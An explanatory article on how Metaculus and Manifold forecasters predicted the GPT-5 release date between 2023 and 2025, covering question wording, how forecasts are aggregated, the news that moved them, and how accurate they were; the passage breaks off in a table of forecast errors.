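# Metaculus forecasts of the GPT-5 release date, 2023–2025

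## What the GPT-5 questions asked and how Metaculus produced a date

GPT-5 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 as the successor to GPT-4. On 15 March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out, the forecasting website Metaculus opened a question titled *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023), and 1,229 people entered forecasts. The question resolved to 7 August 2025, which means that Metaculus entered that date as the official answer, closed the question and scored the forecasts against it.

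Metaculus users submit probabilities for future events and receive scores for accuracy. They don't stake money, unlike traders in a prediction market, who buy and sell shares in an outcome at a price that serves as the forecast. Metaculus instead combines users' probabilities into one forecast, called the community prediction. "The Metaculus date" for GPT-5 usually means the median of that forecast on a particular day.

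### Three questions about one model

| Question | Possible answers | Opened | Scheduled to close | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will OpenAI announce GPT-5? | a date up to 15 May 2026, or later | 15 March 2023 | 14 May 2026 | 1,229 |
| When will GPT-5 be available to the general public? | a date up to 1 January 2026, or later | 28 March 2024 | 1 January 2026 | 113 |
| Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025? | yes or no | 27 February 2025 | 29 November 2025 | 393 |

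Any logged-in user can propose a question on Metaculus, and moderators choose and edit the ones that go live. A user named H559 wrote the 2023 question, here called the announcement question. A year later another user, lbiii, wrote *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), here called the availability question. It was part of a series that Metaculus ran with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, whose newsletter, Understanding AI, inspired the questions. Forecasters on *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) gave only a single probability. Forecasting on that question was due to stop a month before the end of 2025.

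The three answers should be consistent. The probability of an announcement in 2025 should match the share of the announcement question's distribution that falls in that year. The availability date should not come before the announcement date, since OpenAI could hardly release GPT-5 to the public without announcing it. But Metaculus does not enforce consistency between separate questions, and different people forecast on each one at different times. The last median for availability was 12 August 2025, two days before the last median for the announcement, 14 August.

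### How to read a forecast of a date

On a yes/no question, the forecaster moves a slider to a percentage. A date question requires a whole probability distribution, which the forecaster enters as a curve over the calendar that is higher where the event seems more likely. The area under the curve between two dates is the probability that the event falls between them. In the Metaculus interface, a square slider moves the peak, and round sliders change the shape. A forecaster who thinks two separate scenarios are plausible, such as a launch this summer and a long delay, can combine up to five curves and choose the weight of each. A cumulative view shows the probability that the event will have happened by any chosen date.

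Take an invented case. A museum has shut for repairs, a question asks when it will reopen, and the last date that the question allows is 30 June. One forecaster enters this distribution:

| Period | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| January | 10% | 10% |
| February | 15% | 25% |
| March | 25% | 50% |
| April | 20% | 70% |
| May | 15% | 85% |
| June | 5% | 90% |
| After 30 June | 10% | 100% |

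The median date is when the running total reaches 50%, here the end of March. This forecaster thinks the museum is as likely as not to have reopened by then. The total reaches 25% at the end of February and 75% around 10 May, and the span between those two dates is the middle half. Even if the forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, the true date has an even chance of falling outside that span.

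The bottom row has no specific date. It combines July, the following year and never into one probability, so nobody can calculate an average date from a forecast like this one. The median date can still be calculated if that row holds no more than half of the probability. If it holds more, the forecast shows only that the median is "after 30 June".

The announcement question had an upper bound of 15 May 2026. If OpenAI had not announced GPT-5 by then, Metaculus would have resolved the question to "after 15 May 2026". The availability question had an earlier upper bound, 1 January 2026, so the percentages beyond the two bounds are not comparable.

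### How Metaculus combines the forecasts

Metaculus calculates the community prediction from each person's most recent forecast. It numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1, and gives forecast *n* a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer forecasts count more. Its general FAQ describes the result as a median of user forecasts, which fits yes/no questions. For numeric questions, according to a 2025 Metaculus write-up of a tournament for forecasting bots, the site averages the forecasters' probability curves. Metaculus treats date and numeric questions as two versions of the same type, so it presumably combined the GPT-5 date forecasts this way too.

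If Metaculus averaged forecasters' probability curves, the median date on the page was the midpoint of the averaged curve, not the median of 1,229 individual guesses. The two can differ considerably. For example, if half the weight is on spring and half on the following winter, the averaged curve has two peaks, and its median can fall in autumn, when hardly anyone expects the release.

Metaculus gives recent forecasts much more weight. With 1,229 live forecasts, the newest 35 would carry about 40% of the total weight and the newest 70 about 65%, while the older half would share less than 0.01%. As a rule of thumb, the number of people who must enter or update a forecast to shift the community prediction substantially is about the square root of the number already there. That is roughly 35 people on the announcement question and 11 on the availability question. The figure of 1,229 counts everyone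 who took part over almost 29 months, but the date on any given day mostly reflects the several dozen people who forecast most recently. The community prediction can therefore follow the news quickly, but whoever forecasts just after a headline can also sway it.

Under the current default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. The announcement question was scheduled to run for 1,156 days, so the limit would be just under four months. It is unknown how many of the 1,229 forecasters still had a live forecast in August 2025. With fewer live forecasts, it would take even fewer people to move the combined forecast.

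Metaculus also hides the community prediction for a period after a question opens, to stop the first few entries from anchoring the rest. It normally reveals the prediction at what its *Scores FAQ* calls the spot scoring time. For the announcement question, this was 16 March 2023, one day after opening. The wait was three days for the availability question and fifteen for the yes/no question. By default, the community prediction excludes bots.

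### "Announce", "available" and the problem of the name

Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, and they follow its written criteria wherever possible. Metaculus compares those criteria to a legal contract, because forecasters who read the same text should be forecasting the same thing. Public copies of the three GPT-5 question pages lack the full criteria and the fine print, so the titles are the only remaining record of the rules. On the two date questions, the heading "Resolution Criteria" has nothing under it.

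Going by the titles, the announcement question required OpenAI to announce GPT-5 publicly, and the availability question required the general public to be able to use it. A company can announce a model and then limit it to selected testers for months, in which case the first question would have been settled while the second remained open. Whether access through a paid subscription or a waiting list counted as general availability would have depended on the question's detailed criteria.

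The wording of similar questions on other platforms survives. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model*, which covered 2023, required that anyone be able to get access, free or through a paid subscription. Manifold, a play-money prediction market whose prices people read as probabilities, hosted *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?*. Its rules excluded test releases and early previews of the kind that Microsoft's Azure cloud service had given of GPT-4, and required a broad official release that was free or reasonably priced. A second Manifold market, *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025), depended on whether OpenAI "officially releases" the model by that date, so an announcement alone in July would not have been enough. It resolved No on 2 August, five days before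 the launch.

The distinction made no difference on Metaculus. *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese edition of OpenAI's launch post, says the model was opened to all users at once, with more usage for paying subscribers. Both date questions resolved to 17:00 UTC on 7 August, which was 10:00 in San Francisco.

In March 2023, nobody outside OpenAI could be sure that the next major model would be called GPT-5. Under RAND's rules, a model with another name would count if it was the true successor to GPT-4, but an update would not. RAND's example of an update was "GPT-4.5", a name OpenAI later used in February 2025. Under the rules of the Manifold market on a broad release, a model with another name would count only if OpenAI or its chief executive, Sam Altman, made clear that it was the one everybody had been expecting as GPT-5. If OpenAI had launched a successor under a new name without making this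 clear, RAND's question could have resolved yes while Manifold's did not.

If OpenAI had released the model under another name, how Metaculus handled the announcement question would have depended on the missing text. If the criteria required the name "GPT-5", the question would have stayed open while the public used the successor, perhaps until it ran past its upper bound. With a clause like RAND's, the administrators would have entered the successor's date. If the text didn't cover a name change, they could have annulled the question, as Metaculus does when events overturn a key assumption, and nobody would have received a score. The uncertainty also affects how to read the forecasts. Under a strict naming rule, a forecaster who feared a rebrand had good reason to put probability on late dates, regardless of how fast OpenAI was working.

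Metaculus had already had trouble with a question of this type. *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* (Barnett, 2021) drew 37 forecasters, whose median date was 21 August 2022. Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous, its label for cases where the facts are too unclear to settle. The resolution is dated 1 January 2023, about ten weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. Metaculus did not need to make such a ruling for GPT-5 because OpenAI kept the name.

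### What survives of the forecast history

Metaculus showed a graph of the community prediction on each date question's page, with an option to view the question's whole life. The public copies of the pages do not include the data behind those graphs, and no full downloadable history has turned up so far. The available copies come from a few dates, and each gives the forecast at that moment. Several were made after the resolution and repeat the same last median of 14 August 2025, so they do not show how the forecast got there. Between two readings five months apart, the median may have drifted steadily, or it may have jumped after one rumour and stayed there, so a line drawn through both points would be guesswork.

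The copies give a count of 138 or 139 comments on the announcement question, 31 on the availability question and one on the yes/no question, but not the arguments people made in them. The only part of the discussion that survives is from a feature that lets users list and vote on the factors behind a forecast. Users listed a breakout by rival models such as Gemini and Claude, with 28 votes, and its expected effect on the GPT-5 date was "later". Most people would probably have expected strong competition to make OpenAI release GPT-5 sooner.

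## March 2023 to November 2024: the expected 2024 launch that did not come

When Metaculus opened the announcement question, OpenAI was playing down the idea that GPT-5 was on its way. In April 2023 Altman, responding to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development, said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". In May he told Congress that OpenAI had no plans to start in the next six months. *INFER forecasters* (Frick, 2023) reported both statements alongside a forecast from INFER, the crowd forecasting site that later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. On 22 May 2023 its users gave a 4% chance that GPT-5 would be released to the public by the end of that year. The question's final forecast was 2%, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 that year.

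The INFER forecasters reasoned mostly from OpenAI's release history and the competing demands on its computing power. One, ctsats, listed the gaps between OpenAI's earlier models, which had grown from about eight months to almost three years, and put the chance at 1%. Another, heim, noted that OpenAI had to choose between using its machines to train a new model, with an uncertain return, and using them to run ChatGPT for customers, which brought in revenue immediately. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who later worked with Metaculus on the availability question, told INFER that the next model might well take two to three years. Counted from May 2023, that range includes the actual launch date. But the INFER question covered only the rest of 2023, so a forecaster could give it 2% and still expect GPT-5 early in 2024.

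In late 2023, no later than 21 December, the Metaculus crowd's forecast for the announcement of GPT-5 was September 2024, about 18 months after GPT-4. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and another gap of that length would have put GPT-5 at the end of 2025. Manifold traders gave a 62% chance of a release before 2025. Metaculus also calculated a second forecast at that time that accounted for each forecaster's track record. It too had GPT-5 arriving before 2025, so the early date did not come only from inexperienced users.

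Two pieces of news in the second half of 2023 pointed towards a launch. OpenAI applied to trademark the name "GPT-5" in July, and Altman said in November that work on the model had begun. Neither fixed a date, because a company can register a name years before it needs it, and "work" can mean research and preparation as well as training. But the six months that Altman had mentioned to Congress also ended in November, so forecasters had some reason to think that training was starting. No readings of the announcement question from just before and after either event have been found, so their effect on the forecast is unknown.

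### Two conditional questions from 2023

Metaculus also ran two conditional questions on the GPT-5 date. Each had an "if yes" curve for forecasts that assumed a certain event would happen and an "if no" curve for forecasts that assumed it would not. In the first question, the event was a damaging deepfake (a convincing fake made with AI) reaching the front page of a major news source in 2023. In the second, it was a member of the US Congress introducing a bill before 2024 to limit the use of large language models.

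Metaculus (2023) opened the deepfake version on 22 June 2023, and one copy of its forecast survives. Two conflicting copies of the legislation version survive. The one from Metaculus (2023) includes scores, and the one Metaculus displayed late in 2024 does not.

| Condition | 25% point | Median date | 75% point | After 15 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 18 May 2024 | 25 August 2024 | 10 February 2025 | 6.3% |
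| Legislation, with scores | 15 June 2024 | 22 January 2025 | 30 August 2025 | 10.8% |
| Legislation, without scores | 8 August 2024 | 17 November 2025 | after 15 May 2026 | 35.9% |

None of the copies is labeled by branch. Forecasting on both conditionals ended around the start of 2024, when the questions behind the conditions closed, so news from 2024 cannot explain the ten-month gap between the two legislation medians. The medians probably come from opposite branches. Metaculus voids a branch whose condition fails, so the copy with scores should be the branch that came true, but it does not show whether that was the branch with a bill or the one without.

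It is hard to believe that forecasters expected the mere introduction of one bill to shift GPT-5 by most of a year, though that is the literal meaning of the legislation medians. Few of the analysts Frick consulted thought regulation would largely determine the date, and INFER's forecasters did not stress it either. A few people drawing careless or eccentric curves on one branch could have produced the gap. The copies give no forecaster count for either conditional. Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022) had 211 forecasters, but they forecast the deepfake itself, which Metaculus ruled had happened, and some or most of them may never have entered a date for GPT-5.

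The deepfake median of 25 August 2024 is close to the September date on the announcement question, and the two probably reflect much the same opinion. The legislation medians are weaker evidence, and at most suggest that some forecasters in 2023 thought a launch in 2025 or later quite likely.

### From the mid-year report to the training notice

In March 2024 Business Insider, citing two unnamed people familiar with the company, reported that OpenAI was on track to release GPT-5 in the middle of the year, probably in the summer. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release GPT-5 this summer (2024) as BusinessInsider claims?* (2024) reproduces much of the report. Some business customers had already seen demonstrations, and one chief executive called the model "materially better". But the report also gave good reasons to doubt the timing. OpenAI was still training the model and would then put it through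 internal safety tests and red teaming, in which staff and outsiders try to make a model misbehave. This work had no deadline. One trader on the Manifold market trusted the article and still thought a delay "totally possible".

Altman was less definite that month. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, quoted by Fortune (2025), he said OpenAI had "a lot of other important things to release first", and he would not commit to the name GPT-5. The technology site Ars Technica asked OpenAI about the Business Insider report. Judging from the rules of the Manifold market, which mention the reply, OpenAI sent the interview transcript, neither confirming nor denying a summer launch.

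The first of the "other important things" was GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024 and promoted as easier and more intuitive to use. The nearest dated probability is from 28 May, when Manifold traders began the day giving GPT-5 a 68% chance of release in 2024. They evidently expected more from OpenAI that year than GPT-4o. Without a probability from early May, it is impossible to tell whether the launch raised or lowered their expectations.

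Later on 28 May the price fell to 50%. OpenAI (2024) had published a notice about a new safety committee for its board, and mentioned in the second paragraph that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model", meaning a model at the leading edge of what AI can do. The record of the fall comes from a trader, who described it that day in the text of a new Manifold market, *Will we find out by 2026 that OpenAI abandoned an attempt*. The trader wrote that people had commonly believed OpenAI started training GPT-5 in 2023, soon after finishing GPT-4. This fall has the clearest cause of any price movement in the period, since it happened on the day of the news and the trader attributed it to the notice.

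The notice did not name the model. Fortune (2024) took it to be the successor to the one then running ChatGPT. Ars Technica's *OpenAI training its next major AI model, forms new safety committee* (2024) left open whether it was GPT-5 or something beyond it. The notice was also hard to reconcile with the Business Insider report that GPT-5 was already in training by March and good enough to show to customers. Business Insider's sources may have seen an early version or a different model, perhaps GPT-4o, which came out two months later. OpenAI may also have abandoned one training run and started another. On the new Manifold market, traders bet on whether a reputable news source would report an abandoned run by 2026. An early copy of the market shows a 34% chance. In November 2025, after the launch, the chance was down to 7%.

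The rest of the notice also made a summer release seem less likely, though there is no record of traders reacting to it. The new committee had 90 days, until 26 August, to review OpenAI's safety processes, so a summer release of the company's next major model would probably have come before the board received the committee's advice. In June Altman told an audience at the Aspen Ideas Festival that "we still have a lot of work to do on it", as quoted in Tech.co's *When is ChatGPT-5 Release Date, and What New Features Will it Have?*. The summer market resolved No on 1 September.

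### o1-preview, Orion and the end of the 2024 forecasts

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It was the first of the o-series, a line of reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. Eight days later Manifold traders were still betting on a separate GPT-5. One of them asked on Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* whether o1-preview counted. Under that market's naming rule it did not, because OpenAI had not presented it as the model that people expected to be GPT-5. The prices from that page on 20 September can be compared with those for the same dates on Manifold's *OpenAI* topic page on 29 November:

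| Release before | 20 September 2024 | 29 November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 16% | 1.9% |
| January 2025 | 23% | 11% |
| February 2025 | 43% | 21% |
| March 2025 | 62% | 28% |

By September, traders had already moved their main expectation from 2024 to the first two months of 2025. In October the press reported that OpenAI might release a model called Orion by December. *ChatGPT Orion* treats it as a candidate for GPT-5, while BGR's *It's ChatGPT's Second Birthday, But There's Still No Sign Of GPT-5* says the code name refers to a project on AI agents that could control a user's computer. On 31 October Altman promised Reddit users some very good releases before the end of the year but, as What Next Global quoted him, "nothing that we are going to call gpt-5".

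Four weeks later, traders still put the chance of a release before January at 11%. Altman's denial had ruled out only the name GPT-5, and a model called Orion could still have counted on this market. Another Manifold market, on a release before 2025, was at 7% the same day. Its rules, quoted in Manifold's *When will GPT 5 be released?*, excluded any model that came out while a later GPT-5 still seemed to be planned. That may explain the lower probability, although a four-point gap between two play-money markets could easily be noise.

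By the end of November the press had also begun to report that OpenAI and its rivals were having trouble training their next models, and BGR suggested that an update might come in 2025. Digital Trends had noted earlier that month that people first predicted an announcement before the end of 2023, then in the summer of 2024, then late in 2024.

### Why so many people expected 2024

Forecasters expected a 2024 launch before Business Insider published its anonymously sourced report in March 2024. The forecast on the announcement question was already September 2024 in December 2023. The report may have sustained that expectation into the spring, which is compatible with the 68% price in May. Its sources may have been right about OpenAI's plans, since the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected the new model around mid-2024. If they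 were right, the mistake was to treat an internal target as a release date when training and testing were still unfinished.

There is better evidence that forecasters were mistaken about when training began. Traders cut the chance of a 2024 release by 18 points in a day when they read that training had only recently begun. A 2024 launch was a reasonable forecast for people who thought OpenAI had started in 2023. OpenAI had spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before release, and a model that began training in late 2023 could have gone through the same process by the autumn. A model that began in May 2024 would have had seven months for training, testing and adjustment, so 50% still looks high.

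It is less certain that the belief was false. According to the same Wall Street Journal report, the GPT-5 project had been under way for more than 18 months by December 2024, and OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs, so the run in the May notice may not have been the first. Altman's testimony rules out training in the spring of 2023 but not in the last weeks of that year. The price movement shows that traders relied on an early start. The Metaculus forecasters probably did too, since both groups read the same news, but this is a guess.

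The third explanation is that OpenAI put its effort into reasoning models, so o1 took the place of a numbered model and GPT-5 had to wait. Altman's remark in March about releasing other things first fits this, as does heim's point about scarce computing power. The market probabilities offer little support. The chance of a 2024 release fell from 50% on 28 May to 23% on 20 September, but those figures may come from different markets, and much of the decline would have happened without any news. If the chance of a launch had been the same every day, 50% in late May would have fallen to about 28% by 20 September because 115 days had passed without one. A model that had just begun training was more likely to appear late in the year than early, so the passage of time alone should have lowered the probability by less than that, and some of the fall probably reflects news. But there is no figure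 from the days before o1-preview to show how much of the fall was due to o1.

The autumn prices are more informative. On the same assumption of a constant daily chance, the 62% for a release before March 2025 would have declined to about 42% by 29 November. Traders put it at 28%, so they had become more pessimistic for reasons beyond the shorter time left. The reports of training trouble, Altman's answer on Reddit and second thoughts about o1 all fall within those ten weeks, and two prices are not enough to separate their effects. Training delays would also explain why the model was late without any decision to replace it. Fortune described several reports from late 2024 that the new model was behind schedule and over budget.

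In December 2023, the median forecast on the Metaculus announcement question was September 2024. The next surviving median is 5 July 2025, in a copy of the page from either December 2024 or March 2025. The forecast moved about ten months later during this gap of at least a year, but it is unknown how quickly forecasters stopped expecting a 2024 announcement.

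## December 2024 to August 2025: GPT-4.5, a changed plan and the release

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, the successor to its reasoning model o1, on the last day of its "12 Days of OpenAI" announcements. In live notes on the event, the software developer Simon Willison recorded scores of 96.7% for o3 and 83.3% for o1 on a 2024 mathematics competition. According to Quartz, OpenAI planned to launch a smaller version, o3-mini, around the end of January and the full o3 shortly after.

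The same day, the Wall Street Journal published *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), a report on the delays to GPT-5. It described a project, code-named Orion, that was gaining less and less from ever larger datasets. Jabberwocking's blog post *18 months is not an AI crisis* quotes the article's opening: "It isn't clear when—or if—it'll work." The blogger was less alarmed because major releases of Windows take twice as long as the 18 months OpenAI had spent.

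Traders on Manifold had become more pessimistic before the article appeared. Manifold's estimate of the chance of a release before March 2025 fell from 28% on 29 November to 15% on 15 December, though the two figures only appear to come from the same series of prices. If the daily chance of a release had stayed constant, the shorter time remaining would have lowered the estimate only to about 24%.

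### The February roadmap

On 12 February 2025 Altman posted a plan to release Orion as GPT-4.5 and use the name GPT-5 for a different system (reproduced in Willison, 2025). GPT-4.5 would ship next and would be OpenAI's last model without a chain of thought, the written working that a reasoning model produces before it answers. GPT-5 would follow as "a system that integrates a lot of our technology, including o3", and OpenAI would no longer release o3 on its own. When someone asked for the release dates of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, Altman replied "weeks / months".

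The plan for o3 changed suddenly. Futurism pointed out that OpenAI executives had recently said the full model would launch in February or March. Altman presented the change as a simplification. ChatGPT users had to choose from a growing menu of models, and he wanted one system that would decide when to think for a long time.

Before the roadmap, forecasting GPT-5 mostly meant estimating when a very large model would finish training and whether it would be good enough. Around January, a trader on Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Oct 2025?* still thought this way, expecting that OpenAI would have to generate a large amount of text with o3 before it could begin a new pretraining run, the first and longest stage of training, and that this would take a while. After the roadmap, forecasters had to estimate when OpenAI would combine its two lines of models into one product and call it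 GPT-5. OpenAI had already demonstrated o3, and GPT-4.5 was weeks from release. It is unclear how much new training GPT-5 still needed, but its launch no longer depended on Orion being good enough to be called GPT-5.

The change of plan should have made a very late release less likely. A failed training run can delay a project by a year, whereas a company that already has most of the components can usually ship some version sooner. The exact month became harder to predict from outside because it depended on when OpenAI's managers thought the combined system was good enough.

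If OpenAI had released Orion as GPT-5 on the day it released GPT-4.5, the announcement question would have resolved at least 161 days earlier than it did. This was a real possibility, since The Wall Street Journal had described the project as "officially called GPT-5". But some observers think OpenAI reserved full version numbers for increases of about a hundredfold in computing power, and that GPT-4.5 was only about a tenfold increase. If so, the name GPT-4.5 may have suited Orion all along, or it may have come to suit it when the larger model failed to appear.

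The roadmap also came close to announcing GPT-5 in the everyday sense, since Altman had publicly named the model, described it and promised to release it. Metaculus left the question open, and two weeks later it opened the yes/no question on whether OpenAI would announce GPT-5 in 2025, so it evidently regarded the roadmap as a statement of plans. Other sites also had to adapt their rules to the new plan. By 23 February, the rules for Manifold's *When will OpenAI announce o4?* said the market would resolve No if OpenAI folded o4 into GPT-5.

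### GPT-4.5 arrives

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February, 15 days after the roadmap. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) presents it as a research preview for developers and for subscribers to Pro, the most expensive personal plan, with cheaper plans to follow from the next week. It was OpenAI's largest chat model so far, and the company promoted its broad knowledge and natural conversation. But it was weak at the kind of problem that reasoning models handle well. It scored 36.7% on the 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 87.3% for the much smaller o3-mini and 96.7% for o3.

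GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run. OpenAI said it was not a replacement for GPT-4o and had not decided whether to keep offering it to developers long term. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, judged that its capabilities already lagged behind competitors'. Releasing such a model as GPT-5 would have been awkward, which supports the view that OpenAI changed its plans because scaling up pretraining had brought smaller gains than it hoped. The release removed one source of doubt for forecasters, since the large model was now out under another name and GPT-5 was the next major release planned.

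### The Metaculus median of 5 July

One copy of the announcement question from the winter of 2024–25 preserves a full set of forecast figures. The question had 996 forecasters, and their combined forecast had a median date of 5 July 2025. The middle half of the forecast ran from 1 May to 30 September 2025, and 4.3% of the probability lay beyond 15 May 2026. A search index dates the copy to 22 December 2024, but the stored page is dated 12 March 2025. OpenAI published its roadmap and released GPT-4.5 between those dates.

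Neither the search index date nor the stored date is reliable. Index dates can be too early. Another Metaculus copy of the same question has an index date of 30 October 2025 but lists a news story from 8 November. Stored dates may be too late, since a Metaculus copy with a stored date of 17 November 2025 lists no news after 15 September. The forecast could therefore be from either date or some day in between.

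The number of forecasters makes March a slightly more likely date for the copy than December. Another 233 people joined after the copy was made and before the question resolved. That is about 1.0 a day if the copy is from December, down from an average of 1.5 before it, or about 1.6 a day if it is from March, up from 1.4. Interest would normally grow as a launch approached, although a burst of forecasters when the question opened could have inflated the earlier averages.

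The small probability of a very late release, only 4.3% after May 2026, also fits March better. Such a low figure would be odd two days after a major newspaper had questioned whether GPT-5 would work at all, but less so after Altman had said "months". However, two days may have been too short for the combined forecast to change much, since a substantial shift required about 30 new forecasts. March is more likely, but not certain.

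How much foresight the crowd showed depends on the date of the copy. If it is from 22 December, the median was within five weeks of the actual date more than seven months in advance, before OpenAI had described the product it eventually launched. Some of that accuracy would have been luck, because many forecasters in December would have been thinking of Orion, a different model that came out in February as GPT-4.5. If the copy is from 12 March, forecasters already knew the plan and expected to wait a little under four months, but the actual wait was almost five.

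No other dated reading of the Metaculus forecast between the roadmap and the launch has been found. The last median, 14 August, is 40 days later than 5 July, but it is unknown how much of that shift came in April rather than the summer.

### The April reversal

On 4 April Altman announced a "change of plans". OpenAI would release o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, separately after all, "probably in a couple of weeks", and GPT-5 "in a few months". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'* (2025) quotes his three reasons: OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than it had first thought, combining everything smoothly was harder than expected, and it wanted enough computing capacity for "unprecedented demand".

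The first reason is one a company would give for any delay, though it may also have been true. The second and third are ordinary problems of finishing and launching a product. Altman did not suggest that GPT-5 was in doubt.

OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, 12 days after the post, and said in the launch announcement that it was still bringing the o-series and the GPT series together. It released o3-pro, a stronger version of o3, on 10 June. These releases made GPT-5 less urgent for OpenAI because customers could already use its best reasoning models, and a forecaster could reasonably have moved the expected date back for that reason too.

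A Manifold market on the exact month of release gives the only hint of prices before and after the change of plan. Around the middle of March, an order to buy shares in a May release at 60% was filled. On 11 April, Manifold put May at 29%, June at 19% and July at 15%. The fall in May's price is consistent with the news, but the market had only 38 traders, and a single order is poor evidence of what they believed. Some prices were also out of date, since the market still showed small probabilities for months that had already passed, including 0.4% for November 2024.

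### How a delay moved the odds

Manifold prices from April and July show what happened as spring passed without a release. The April figures come from a set of small markets that asked whether GPT-5 would be out before the first of each month. The July figures come from the larger market on a broad release, which had 599 traders. Subtracting each price from the next gives the probability for each period:

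| Release | 13 April 2025 | 12 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before August | 46% | 24% |
| August | 24% | 51% |
| September | 14% | 10% |
| October to December | 7% | 7% |
| After 2025 | 9% | 8% |

The chance of a release before August fell by 22 points, while the chance of an August release rose by 27. The chance of a release in 2025 rose only from 91% to 92%. A delay of a few weeks or months mostly shifts probability from the nearest months to the months just after.

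A moderate delay would have had little effect on the chance of a release within 2025, because the end of the year was still far away. If traders had pushed every date in their 13 April forecast back by three months, that chance would have dropped only from 91% to 84%. The chance of a release before August would have dropped from 46% to 1%, because the original forecast gave only a 1% chance of a release before May. In the autumn of 2024, a similar delay had ruined the forecasts of a release that year, because little of the year remained.

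Some of the change in the table would have happened without any news. In April, traders on the small markets gave a 31% chance of a release before July. When June ended without GPT-5, that probability had to move to later dates. If it had spread over them in proportion to their April probabilities, the chance of a release would have been 22% before August, 57% before September and 87% before the end of the year. The actual July prices were 24%, 75% and 92%. The price for a release before August is close to what the passage of time alone would produce, but the price for one before September is 18 points higher, so by July traders had probably found some further reason to expect an August release.

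The comparison is less exact because the forecasts come from different markets. On 17 April, a Manifold page of AI forecasts showed a 17% chance of a release before July and a 51% chance before August, under labels that match those of the larger market. If those prices do come from that market, its chance of a release before August fell from 51% to 24%. On 13 April, the small markets had shown a 31% chance of a release before July. The 14-point gap reflects how few people were trading, as the market for a release before October had only 19 traders. All three April sources showed a substantial chance of a release by the end of July, but their estimates differed.

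### The summer hints and the launch

OpenAI had not given a release date as of 20 June, according to the background text of *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?*. That market stood at 19% on 13 July, close to the larger market's 24% the day before. By then, traders on the larger market gave August alone about an even chance, and it is not clear why.

The surviving public hints about the launch date came later, in July. Altman wrote on 19 July that the launch would come "soon", according to The AI Report's *Retrospective*. HotHardware's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5, A Smarter, Faster AI With A Unified Agent System* reports that Altman confirmed an early August launch in a July tweet. The two accounts may describe the same post, in which case "early August" may have come from press reports at the time. Either way, anyone following the news in late July had good reason to expect GPT-5 within weeks.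 The last Metaculus median, which fell a week after the actual launch, is consistent with that.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, 176 days after the roadmap and 125 days after the change of plans. Altman's "months" in February and "a few months" in April were both correct, but too vague to help a forecaster much in choosing between June and September. His more specific promises were less reliable. OpenAI released o3 on its own about two months after the roadmap, although he had said it would not.

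The product largely matched the February description. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that decides which of the two should answer. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as the default for signed-in users. Customers on the Enterprise and Edu plans got access the following week.

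OpenAI also said it planned to merge these abilities into a single model in the near future. It had therefore launched GPT-5 before finishing the integration, using a router to connect separate models. Waiting for a single model would have delayed the release, perhaps by months. Forecasters in the spring could not have known which version OpenAI would release.

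## How accurate the forecasts were

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the median date was a week away on the announcement question and five days away on the availability question. Metaculus still displays the last distribution for each:

| Question | 25% point | Median date | 75% point | Beyond the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 30 July 2025 | 14 August 2025 | 12 September 2025 | 2.4% |
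| Availability | 3 August 2025 | 12 August 2025 | 3 September 2025 | 5.5% |

An error of a week is weak evidence of skill here, because by late July anyone who followed the news expected GPT-5 soon. A forecaster who predicted every day that the release was a week away would also have ended with a seven-day error.

The medians also look more accurate than they should. On launch day, a quarter of the probability on the announcement question was on dates before 30 July, which had already passed without an announcement. It must have come from forecasts that people had not updated. If the probability was spread evenly between the published points, about 38% of it was on dates before the launch. Removing that part and rescaling the rest moves the median to about 5 September, four weeks after the launch. The same correction moves the median for the availability question to about 28 August.

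The combined forecast therefore lagged behind OpenAI's notice of the launch event. If most of its weight had come from people who had seen the notice, the curve would have been concentrated on 7 August. Traders on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, were quicker to expect a release. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* reports that they put the chance of a release by 10 August at 75%, and attributes this to Altman's appearance on a podcast, his posts on X and press leaks. On Metaculus's announcement question, the chance of an announcement by 10 August was below 50%, even with the impossible dates included.

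The yes/no question on a 2025 announcement finished at 99.9%, but Metaculus resolved it on 8 August, so forecasters had a day after the launch to update their predictions.

### Errors at longer lead times

Earlier readings are a better test. The table below adds four estimates from Manifold, because the Metaculus record has such large gaps.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Lead time | Median date | Error | Outcome in middle half? |
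|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2023 | Announcement question | 604 days | September 2024 | 311–340 days early | unknown |
| By about January 2024 | Conditional: deepfake | about 580 days | 25 August 2024 | 347 days early | no |
| By about January 2024 | Conditional: legislation, copy with scores | about 580 days | 22 January 2025 | 197 days early | yes |
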